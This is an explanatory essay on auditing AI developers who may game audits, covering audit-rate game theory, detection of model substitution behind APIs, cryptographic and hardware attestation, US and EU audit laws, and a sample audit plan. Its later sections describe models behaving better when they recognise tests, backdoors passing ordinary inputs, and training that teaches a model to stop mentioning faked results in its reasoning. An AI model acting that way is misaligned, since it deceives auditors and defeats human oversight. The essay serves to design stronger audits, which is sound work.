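Some auditors check what people report about themselves. The U.S. Supplemental Security Income programme, for example, pays benefits only to applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets, but it can't check every claim. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. A large population of applicants then responds. If several responses are equally good for the applicants, the model assumes the one that is worst for the agency.

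In their simplest example, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant from the first half who claims 2 and gets caught pays a penalty of 4. If the agency audits a share p of the claims for 2, lying is worth 2 − 4p and honesty is worth 1, so the two are equal at p = 25%. At exactly 25%, everyone in the first half might still lie, which would leave the agency with a payoff of 0.25. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. An agency that audits 26% of these claims gives up only about 0.005 of that payoff to make sure applicants are honest.

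Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts an agency that commits to its policy. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit rates without changing what any applicant wants to do. This generalizes the committed auditor's response to a doubled fine.

When nearly everyone is entitled to the highest payment, the best policy may be to let the few others claim it too, because paying them can cost less than auditing enough claims to stop them.

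Das and colleagues prove that an agency gains no advantage by waiting to see the claims before setting its audit rates, as long as penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. The proof assumes a population so large that no single claim affects the totals, so it doesn't cover an auditor of a few frontier developers. The researchers list smaller populations as an open problem.

### When privacy rules blur the results

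A developer can also respond by choosing which problems to fix. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, for audits that protect personal data with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. A fixed privacy budget limits the statistics' total accuracy, and the auditor divides this budget among areas of harm, such as errors affecting different groups. The auditor also announces how much capacity for follow-up investigations each area will get.

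The developer then divides its efforts to reduce harm. It wants to keep down its own costs and the harm that the auditor is likely to act on, so it works hardest on the areas the auditor can see best. Burnat and Davidson score an auditor's policy by its observability gap, the sum over all areas of

importance × remaining harm × (1 − visibility),

where visibility is the area's share of follow-up capacity multiplied by a measure of how informative its statistic is.

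In the worked example, three areas start with one unit of harm each, and society considers the first area three times as important as either of the others. The auditor can treat all three equally or give the first area 60% of the follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget.

| | Equal treatment | Priority for area 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining harm in area 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Remaining harm in areas 2 and 3 (each) | 0.84 | 0.95 |
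| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

Giving priority to area 1 reduces the observability gap by 17% but weighted harm by only about 5%. The gap exaggerates the benefit because harm adds less to it when the auditor can see that harm, even if the people affected are no better off. Without the weights, total harm rises by 3%, so the case for this policy depends on the weights being right.

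Burnat and Davidson also prove that dividing resources in proportion to initial harm isn't always best. In their counterexample, two areas are equally harmful, but the noise distorts the statistic more in the second. The auditor can improve on an equal split by moving some of the privacy budget to the second area, where extra accuracy makes more difference.

In simulations, the researchers searched for better policies by calculating how the developer would respond. Except under the tightest privacy budget, where all the policies performed similarly, the ones they found reduced the observability gap by 5% to 14% compared with an equal split when all areas were equally important, and by 20% to 44% when importance varied. Part of the larger reduction comes from giving priority to important areas. Compared with a policy that divided resources in proportion to importance, the reduction was 13%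 to 20%, which better estimates what the auditor gains by anticipating the developer's response. The simulated developers behaved as the theory assumes, and Burnat and Davidson say that nobody has yet tested whether real ones do.

### Unknown gains and limited fines

All these policies depend on the developer's payoffs, which the auditor has to estimate. Suppose a violation gains the developer 1.1 and the auditor thinks it gains 1. An inspection rate of 21% then leaves the developer a profit of 0.05, and a rational developer will break the rule every time. Inspecting 31% of the time would deter any violation that gains less than 1.55, at an extra cost of only 0.10 per round. Underestimating the gain therefore hurts the auditor much more than overestimating it.

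The gain also depends on how hard it is to comply. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can qualify honestly at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs a further 2. With a 5% chance of detection, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant qualifies honestly. The break-even point is 20%, but it would fall to 5% if qualifying honestly cost 0.3. Help with compliance can therefore replace some inspections.

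An auditor can use the results of earlier audits to learn about gains, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculate how quickly. The other side may be just as uncertain about the auditor. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, analyse how to divide inspections among several locations when neither side knows the other's resources. They assume that whatever one side wins, the other loses. This doesn't fit the developer's example, where the auditor gained from announcing a policy and the developer lost nothing.

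Deterrence also needs a fine that the developer expects to pay. If the law or the developer's limited assets cap the fine below the gain from cheating, cheating stays profitable even when detection is certain. Where the fine can go higher, a regulator may want to save money by inspecting rarely and imposing enormous fines. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that organisations prefer this combination when they don't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties.

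### Whether developers respond as predicted

The even split protects against a developer who can move a violation from A to B without losing any of the gain, but many developers can't. A lender whose most profitable rule disadvantages one group usually can't earn the same profit by disadvantaging another. If moving to B reduced the gain from 1 to 0.5, the auditor would need only half the chance of detection there. Volkswagen and Meta adapted to where they expected regulators to look, but two cases can't show how often companies do this, or whether they calculate as carefully as the developers in the models.

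Lin and colleagues' model predicts that an auditor may run fewer inspections as requests to delete data increase, because companies then delete less thoroughly and are easier to catch. They say this matches a recent fall in audits in China. That fall could have many other causes, such as smaller budgets, so it is weak, indirect evidence for the model.

Agarwal and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt the mixed equilibrium, in which the auditor inspects 20% of the time and the developer breaks the rule 10% of the time. They show that players who adjust gradually don't generally settle there. If the auditor inspects only 10% of the time, the developer gains by breaking the rule, so it does so more often. Once the violation rate passes 10%, inspecting becomes worthwhile, so the auditor does more of it. When the inspection rate passes 20%, the developer starts to comply, and the auditor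 eventually cuts back. The two rates can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it.

Agarwal and colleagues studied AI models in training, one writing code and another checking it. They adjusted the rewards as the models changed, which reduced false claims of success in the code-writing model's answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. Companies may behave differently from models in training, so the result doesn't establish that real audits fall into such cycles. But an auditor can break a cycle by keeping to the announced inspection rate, even after years of finding nothing.

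## Check that the audited model is the one in use

Inspections and fines deter a developer only if the auditor inspects the system that customers use. If the lender adds its hidden refusal band after passing the audit, the estimate is still accurate for the audited model but no longer describes the decisions customers get.

Chatbots change more often than lending rules. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name of an online model stands for a configuration that includes its weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name, and two users may get different configurations on the same day. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout,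 so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

OpenAI has attached a code to some answers that is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names over two months in 2026. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223, although four of the six names were dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the code covers, so some changes may reflect new hardware that had no effect on the answers. An auditor therefore can't treat a new code as proof that the model's behaviour has changed.

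### Ordinary and strategic updates

Most updates aren't attempts to evade an audit. If the lender has only retrained its model on recent data, the auditor can ask about the same people again. If 148 randomly chosen people from each group all get the same decisions as before, the auditor can be 95% confident that the gap has changed by at most five points. The calculation is the same as in the 306-query audit.

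A lender that updates its model but deliberately keeps the recorded decisions would pass this check. To guard against this, the auditor has to draw new people. If the lender still claims to follow the cutoff rule, this means repeating the random check of 296 queries.

### Updates that keep the gap the same

Yan and Zhang's guarantee against later changes covers only models that agree with the recorded answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider this too restrictive, because a developer who must keep all those answers can hardly change the model. They let the developer change any answer as long as the demographic parity gap stays the same.

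For example, the smaller lender with four grades of applicant has a gap of 20 points whether it approves grades 2 to 4 or only grade 4. It could switch from the first rule to the second without changing the gap, even though an auditor may have recorded approvals at grades 2 and 3. Ajarra and Basu call an audit weak if it finds one permitted rule with the right gap, and strong if it finds all of them. Neither kind protects applicants from other effects of the update, which here lowers the approval rate from 90% to 40% in one group and from 70% to 20% in the other.

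The number of samples needed depends on how many ways the permitted models can treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with the statistical-parity (SP) dimension, which is similar to the VC dimension but ignores differences that don't affect the gap. For example, with two people from one group and one from the other, a family of models that can produce any pattern of decisions has eight patterns but only five different gaps: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 points. The SP dimension is then log₂ 5, or about 2.3, while the VC dimension is 3. The paper's general formula doesn't always match this reasoning. With one person from each group, it gives two patterns, although three gaps are possible.

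The number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε². For a finite class of N permitted models, the paper gives a sufficient number on the order of

(18/ε²) ln(8N/η).

Taken at face value, that is about 86,000 samples for 1,001 models with ε = η = 0.05, compared with 2,952 to measure the current gap alone, because the estimate has to be accurate for every permitted model at once. But most of those samples don't have to be queries, since the auditor knows the permitted models and can run them on applicants already on file. Only the current model's gap requires answers from the developer.

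The auditor needs to know which models the developer might switch to, and needs honest answers for a random sample of people. In the paper's setup, the developer supplies both. Ajarra and Basu also prove that no audit of this kind works if the class of models the developer might switch to has an infinite VC dimension.

In tests that replaced a logistic regression model with a small neural network or a random forest, the error in the estimated gap with 1,000 samples was 2.3 points on data about criminal defendants and 0.8 points on data about students. Both errors exceed the 0.5-point tolerance that the method met, according to the paper's text. Even with a perfect estimate, the auditor would have to confirm that the developer installed one of the approved models.

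### Compare the served model with a trusted copy

If the auditor has a copy of the approved model, it can compare the copy's answers with those of the public service. Even two identical chatbots will often word their answers differently, so the auditor has to test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

In the test from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the auditor sends 100 prompts to the service once each and runs each prompt 100 times on the local copy. The auditor scores every answer by how unexpected its words are given the copy's predictions, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's 100. Every rank is equally likely if the models are identical, but the service's answers tend to cluster at certain ranks if it uses a different model. The provider would find it hard to tell the prompts from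 normal traffic because they come from real conversations and the auditor sends each only once.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers who answered some share of prompts with a modified model. They averaged the chance of detection over all shares from 0% to 100%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Modification | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 39% to 64% |
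| Weights compressed to 8 bits each | 5% to 13% |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86% to 90% |

For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, the detection rate was no higher than the false-alarm rate. In tests of commercial services, the researchers detected a difference at both providers of a Llama model in over 96% of trials. A rival test flagged a Mistral model every time, but the rate fell to 21% when the researchers restored the space that the provider had left out at the start of each answer.

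Honest providers can also differ in how they set the randomness of answers, penalise repetition or add instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the rank test to allow for such differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted test had no power to detect a provider who answered 10% of them with another model. The paper's own method corrects for the overall randomness of the answers, then counts those to which the local copy still assigns a very low probability. It raises an alarm if it counts more than five to eight among 200 answers, depending on the model and request settings.

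In tests on 26 ordinary services, the new method wrongly flagged each one at most 7% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. In one setting, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. This is a serious weakness for an auditor checking whether a developer has returned to an older, less safe version.

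### Choose inputs that reveal the change

*Trust from afar* (2026) compares GPT-2, a small early language model, with fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions, and with a responder that switches models when it detects a test. Whether the auditor found a difference depended mainly on the test inputs, not on the kind of modification. The switching responder passed tests of repeated words but failed a single test that mixed different kinds of input. A model backdoored with a hidden trigger passed on every ordinary kind of input, but one query designed with the trigger in mind exposed it.

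A single query was enough only because the auditor knew what kind of trigger to look for. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to test at random, which usually misses rare triggers. According to the paper, no statistical test alone can rule out a developer who switches models during an audit. Zhu and colleagues likewise didn't test their method against a provider who knew exactly how it worked.

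Auditors without a copy of the model can compare its current answers with earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that looks for inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can then shift it towards one of them. The method cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best one that uses only the model's text. It suits routine monitoring, but a developer who learned the inputs could preserve the old answers to them.

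When the suspect is a reseller, the auditor can also use the developer's official service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compared the two and detected all 155 substitutions it tested, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. This doesn't work when the suspect is the developer, because the official service is then the one the auditor needs to check.

### Monitor the system over several years

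Regulators increasingly ask companies to report on their systems at regular intervals. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to publish reports every six months and undergo yearly audits. A developer can respond to such a schedule by changing what it reports and when.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates 12 reporting rounds, equivalent to six years. In each round, the developer reports a fairness figure and the size of the sample behind it. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true figure and raises an alarm when the reported figure differs from it by more than the margin of error.

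The five simulated behaviours are reporting old figures, overstating every figure by five points, choosing the most favourable of several estimates, shrinking the sample while overstating the result, and overstating only in rounds without an audit. The five audit policies are a single audit, an audit every third round, audits on four random dates announced in advance, regular audits with a minimum sample size, and extra audits after a suspicious result. The table shows the policies and behaviours that differ most.

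| Developer's behaviour | Audit every third round | Same schedule with a minimum sample | Extra audits after a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates every figure | Alarm in round 3 | Alarm in round 3 | Alarm in round 5 |
| Shrinks the sample and overstates | No alarm | Alarm in round 3 | No alarm |
| Overstates only between scheduled audits | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

A developer can hide an exaggeration by shrinking the sample, because a small sample has a wide margin of error. With 1,000 people the margin is about three points, so the auditor notices a five-point exaggeration. With 100 people the margin is almost ten points, and the auditor misses it. A minimum sample size helps, but more frequent audits don't. The minimum also penalises honest developers who have few users, so the auditor may need to make exceptions for them.

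Extra audits address a different problem. Against a developer who always overstates, the auditor with a regular schedule leaves eight of the 12 rounds unchecked. The auditor who adds audits after a suspicious result leaves only four unchecked, despite starting later. Part of this improvement comes from doing twice as many audits.

The last behaviour goes undetected under every policy whose dates the developer knows, including random dates announced in advance. When Burnat and Davidson kept the four random dates private, the auditor caught both developers they tried in all 30 runs. One overstated every figure, and the other guessed which four rounds would be audited and was honest only in those. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, so a guess is very unlikely to match all the real dates. However, a more cautious developer who overstated in only one round would go undetected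 two-thirds of the time.

The paper's abstract overstates the simulator's connection to real platforms by describing it as calibrated to published audits under the Digital Services Act. Only the six-month interval comes directly from the law. Burnat and Davidson chose the five-point exaggeration and the sample sizes to make the behaviours visible, and describe the published audits as context, "not a per-platform fit". The simulated developers also follow fixed rules and have no profits to protect. The simulation is useful for finding weaknesses in an audit schedule, but not for estimating how often companies exploit them.

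### Commit to a model before the audit

Random audits still leave some rounds unchecked. A developer could instead commit to its model with the kind of digest that Godinot and colleagues use for answers. A substitute model would not match that digest.

The developer can show that the committed model produced a particular answer by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing why. Users could check this themselves if the developer published the model's weights, but *zkComposer* (2026) notes that developers treat the weights as trade secrets.

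Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who sees the audit data before committing to a model can build one that behaves well on that data and badly elsewhere. One of their models was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. Every proof was valid, and the developer never switched models. Six of the nine published schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable.

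To prevent this, the auditor should draw the audit data after the developer commits, and independently of the model and its training data. If the auditor reuses the data to audit the developer's next model, the problem returns.

Proofs are also slow. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that an earlier method took about four minutes to prove one answer from a network with only 130 parameters. With OATH, customers get answers almost as quickly as usual, and the system records each query so that the developer can't alter it later. The auditor then asks for proofs of a random sample of the answers. If the developer used another model for 1% of the answers, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it, however many customers there were.

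This reduced the average time per query to under ten seconds for a network with 42.5 million parameters. The largest chatbots have thousands of times as many parameters, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still describes the burden that existing proof systems place on the developer as prohibitive for large models.

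### Let the hardware identify the model

Secure enclaves avoid most of that computation. The hardware records which model and software it has loaded and signs each answer with a key tied to this record. If the developer changes anything the record covers, the record changes too. The record therefore needs to include the hidden instructions and filters as well as the weights, or the developer could make the system less safe without changing the part the auditor checks.

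Ristea and Mavroudis say this protects against concealed updates if the provider sets up the enclave correctly, but not if the provider controls the whole attestation system. They also say commercial AI services lack the infrastructure to manage the necessary keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that people can trace them to specific weights.

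| Check | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New queries after an update | The model still behaves as it did in the audit | The auditor gets the same answers as customers |
| Random timing | The developer behaves the same between audits | The dates stay secret, and the auditor can learn the true figures |
| Cryptographic commitment with proofs | The developer answers with the committed model | The audit data were independent of the model, and the cryptography is secure |
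| Hardware attestation | The developer runs the recorded configuration | The manufacturer and the holders of the keys are trustworthy |

Proofs and signatures cover only the answers that carry them. A developer could send the auditor's queries to a secure machine and everyone else's to an ordinary one. To prevent this, customers' software has to reject unsigned answers, or the auditor has to check a random sample of the answers that customers received.

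## Set the terms of an audit of a frontier developer

An auditor can't sample customers' conversations or run private tests in an enclave unless the developer cooperates. For frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, a contract or a law therefore has to settle the auditor's rights before the first query.

### What each form of access can check

| Form of access | Assumption it helps the auditor check | What it leaves untested |
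|---|---|---|
| Public interface, used as an ordinary customer | Customers get the same answers as the auditor | Rare failures, and models used only inside the company |
| Logs of real use | Test inputs resemble what users ask | Whether the developer left records out |
| Weights and internal activity | The model isn't hiding abilities or treating tests differently | Whether customers get this model, and what they ask it |
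| Training records | The developer hasn't trained on the tests or against the auditor's measurements | Training runs missing from the records |
| Staff interviews | Staff follow the written procedures | How the model behaves, and anything staff don't know or won't say |

Access to the weights can't replace the logs, because even the probe in Srivastava's white-box theorem needed inputs from real use. The weights are more useful for finding out what a model could do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving auditors versions of the model without safety guardrails, which show how bad things could get if the guardrails failed.

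An auditor can also have excellent access to the wrong model. Developers keep many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A correct finding about the public chatbot misleads readers who take it to cover the whole company. An auditor can look for undisclosed models by comparing the company's records of computing power with the training runs it has declared.

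### What the auditor still takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four assurance levels. The cost estimates are its own, and it describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
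| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to weights, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

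The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These levels can catch carelessness but aren't designed to catch a developer determined to cheat. In January 2026, the paper estimated that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though they are frank about what the lower levels miss.

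An auditor can make cheating harder without waiting for level 3. If the contract allows it, the auditor can use secret random selection and make purchases through ordinary customer accounts in a short audit.

### What laws and commitments require in late 2026

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of any American state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as unique to Illinois, whose law otherwise resembles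 those of California and New York.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model could be dangerous. An auditor might therefore confirm compliance without querying the model. The act grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it doesn't mention queries, weights or interviews, so auditors will have to argue that these are included. It also has no rule on whether the developer may see the auditor's tests beforehand.

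California's law does not require audits. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), large developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same summary. It sets no minimum for outside involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that there was none. The developer decides whom to invite and what they test. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates wanted mandatory audits in both states, but the final laws left them out.

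New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the first fine alone can't deter a violation that brings a release forward by even a few profitable days, however good the audit is.

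The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer selects the evaluators. Signatories also agree not to train on outside evaluators' test inputs or outputs without permission, which restricts one form of influence over the evaluation.

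The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later, by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines also don't specify what access the auditors will get or who will choose the tests.

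Under all these arrangements, the developer has a large say in who audits it. Even if it can't see the questions, it can hire an auditor whose methods it knows. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and calls for urgent research on other ways to pay for audits. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial remedy for online platforms. As Cen and Alur note, an auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, or sell it other services in the year before or after the audit.

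### When the model recognises the test

An audit can also fail even if the developer is honest, because the model may behave differently when an input looks like a test. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

A developer can cause this difference without meaning to. Test prompts are often short, self-contained and obviously about something dangerous. If training rewards good behaviour mostly on prompts like these, a model can learn to behave well on prompts with those features without learning to behave equally well on others.

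Suppose a model with GPT-5.2's recognition rates never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, and breaks it 1% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.95% in real use and 0.011% in the evaluation, about 86 times lower. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an auditor would need about 27,000 traditional test prompts or about 315 inputs from real use. This is the gap between ρ and ρ′ in Srivastava's theorem, and it arises here without a cryptographic trigger or anyone trying to hide something.

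That example is deliberately extreme. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without a prompt, and may not act differently if it does. The auditor can present the same task both as an obvious test and as an ordinary request, then compare the model's behavior. Replaying real conversations also helps, because they look less like tests.

### When training spoils a measurement

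Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it for signs of misconduct. This works only if training hasn't taught the model to leave those signs out.

A developer could accidentally teach a model to hide its shortcuts. Suppose a model takes a shortcut, such as faking a result, in 30 of every 100 tasks and openly discusses it in 20 of them. The developer means to penalise the shortcuts but mistakenly penalises the written reasoning that mentions them. The model may then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of avoiding them. If it still takes shortcuts in 30 tasks but discusses only five, an auditor who counts only the discussed ones will report a 75% fall in shortcuts.

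The auditor can't tell from the reasoning alone whether a model takes few shortcuts or no longer mentions them. The contract should therefore require the developer to disclose any training that rewarded or penalised something the auditor measures, even by accident. This includes training against the forecaster, which can improve the tail forecasts discussed earlier. Disclosure shouldn't automatically mean failing the audit, or developers will have a reason not to look for such mistakes. The auditor can instead rely less on the affected measurement and use another that played no part in training.

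### A plan for 10,000 queries

Suppose the contract lets a chatbot break a written safety rule in at most one reply in 1,000, and the auditor can run 10,000 queries. The auditor could divide the queries as follows.

| Part of the audit | Queries | What the developer knows | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays of randomly chosen recent conversations | 5,000 | The limit, sample size and pass mark | Which conversations |
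| Search for severe failures in ten areas | 3,000 | The areas, with at least 200 queries in each | The prompts, and where the other 1,000 queries go |
| The same tasks as obvious tests and as ordinary requests | 1,000 | That the comparison will happen | The tasks and wording |
| Requests from ordinary customer accounts | 1,000 | That there will be five rounds during the year | The dates, accounts and prompts |

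Half of the queries are a random sample of real use, and only these determine whether the chatbot meets the limit. It passes if at most one of these 5,000 replies breaks the rule. A chatbot that breaks the rule an average of once in 1,000 replies has a 4% chance of passing, and one that breaks it once in 10,000 has a 91% chance. If experts spend five minutes on each reply, this part takes about 420 hours. A model-assisted estimate would save little of that work when failures are this rare.

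The auditor searches for failures too rare or too severe to leave to a random sample. With 200 queries in an area, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1.5% of the prompts tried there. The minimum for each area stops the developer from finding an area that the auditor ignores, and the other 1,000 queries let the auditor follow up suspicious answers. The auditor should run part of the search on a version of the model without filters.

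In the third part, 500 queries of each kind are enough to measure the difference in a common behaviour, such as refusing borderline requests, to within about nine percentage points. The last part uses identity tests of 200 requests each to check whether customers still get the audited model.

The contract should also say in advance what triggers a fuller audit. If two or more of the 5,000 replies break the rule, the auditor replays 10,000 new conversations and passes the chatbot only if at most two of the new replies break it. Over both stages, the chatbot at the limit has a 4.3% chance of passing, while the one that fails once in 10,000 replies has a 99% chance. The second stage therefore protects good developers from failing by bad luck and gives bad ones little extra chance of passing.

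Other triggers would be a confirmed severe failure, a difference of more than nine points between results on obvious tests and on ordinary requests, a failed identity test, or undisclosed training against one of the auditor's measurements. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding the evidence.

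The paper's example of a level 1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Readers can't tell from this how common a failure would have to be for the auditor to notice it. The auditor in this plan could write:

> In conversations from November, the chatbot broke the rule in fewer than one reply in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the developer's logs were complete and that the experts judged the replies correctly. A separate search found no severe failures, but it can't rule out rare ones. The audit didn't cover models used only inside the company. This finding lapses if the developer changes the model, its hidden instructions or its filters.

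It would be impractical for the audit to lapse after every small change, so the contract needs a definition of a material change. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that experts haven't yet agreed on one. Until they do, the auditor could repeat a small part of the audit after minor updates and all of it after a new training run.

### Developers' objections

Developers may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. The law often protects these secrets; Cen and Alur cite a California privacy law that doesn't require businesses to divulge them in risk assessments. The Illinois act lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to work on company premises, and impose confidentiality. These restrictions protect secrets, but working on the developer's premises could let the developer watch the tests. The contract should limit what the auditor can take away without letting the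 developer see what the auditor asks. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends test environments that the developer can neither observe nor influence.

Security is a more serious concern, because stolen weights could be used without the developer's safeguards. But most of the 10,000-query plan needs only the model's answers, and the auditor can run the rest on the developer's secured machines. The auditor should have access to the weights only for questions that require it.

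The cost of an audit is modest for the companies these laws cover. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a level 1 audit at the estimated price would cost 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost 0.2%. Delay could be more expensive if a release has to wait for the result. There may also be too few qualified auditors. MultiState points out that the 2028 start date in Illinois leaves time to build expertise, but the companies in the White House accord have given themselves less than a month.

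Finally, a developer may fear that secret tests will be arbitrary. The auditor can ease much of this fear by publishing the limit, the sample size and the pass mark, and by giving the random numbers to a third party before the audit. The search for severe failures has to depend on the auditor's judgement, so the developer should be able to examine and contest any failure the auditor relies on, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements. Examining the failures reveals some of the prompts, so the auditor has to replace those prompts before the next audit.
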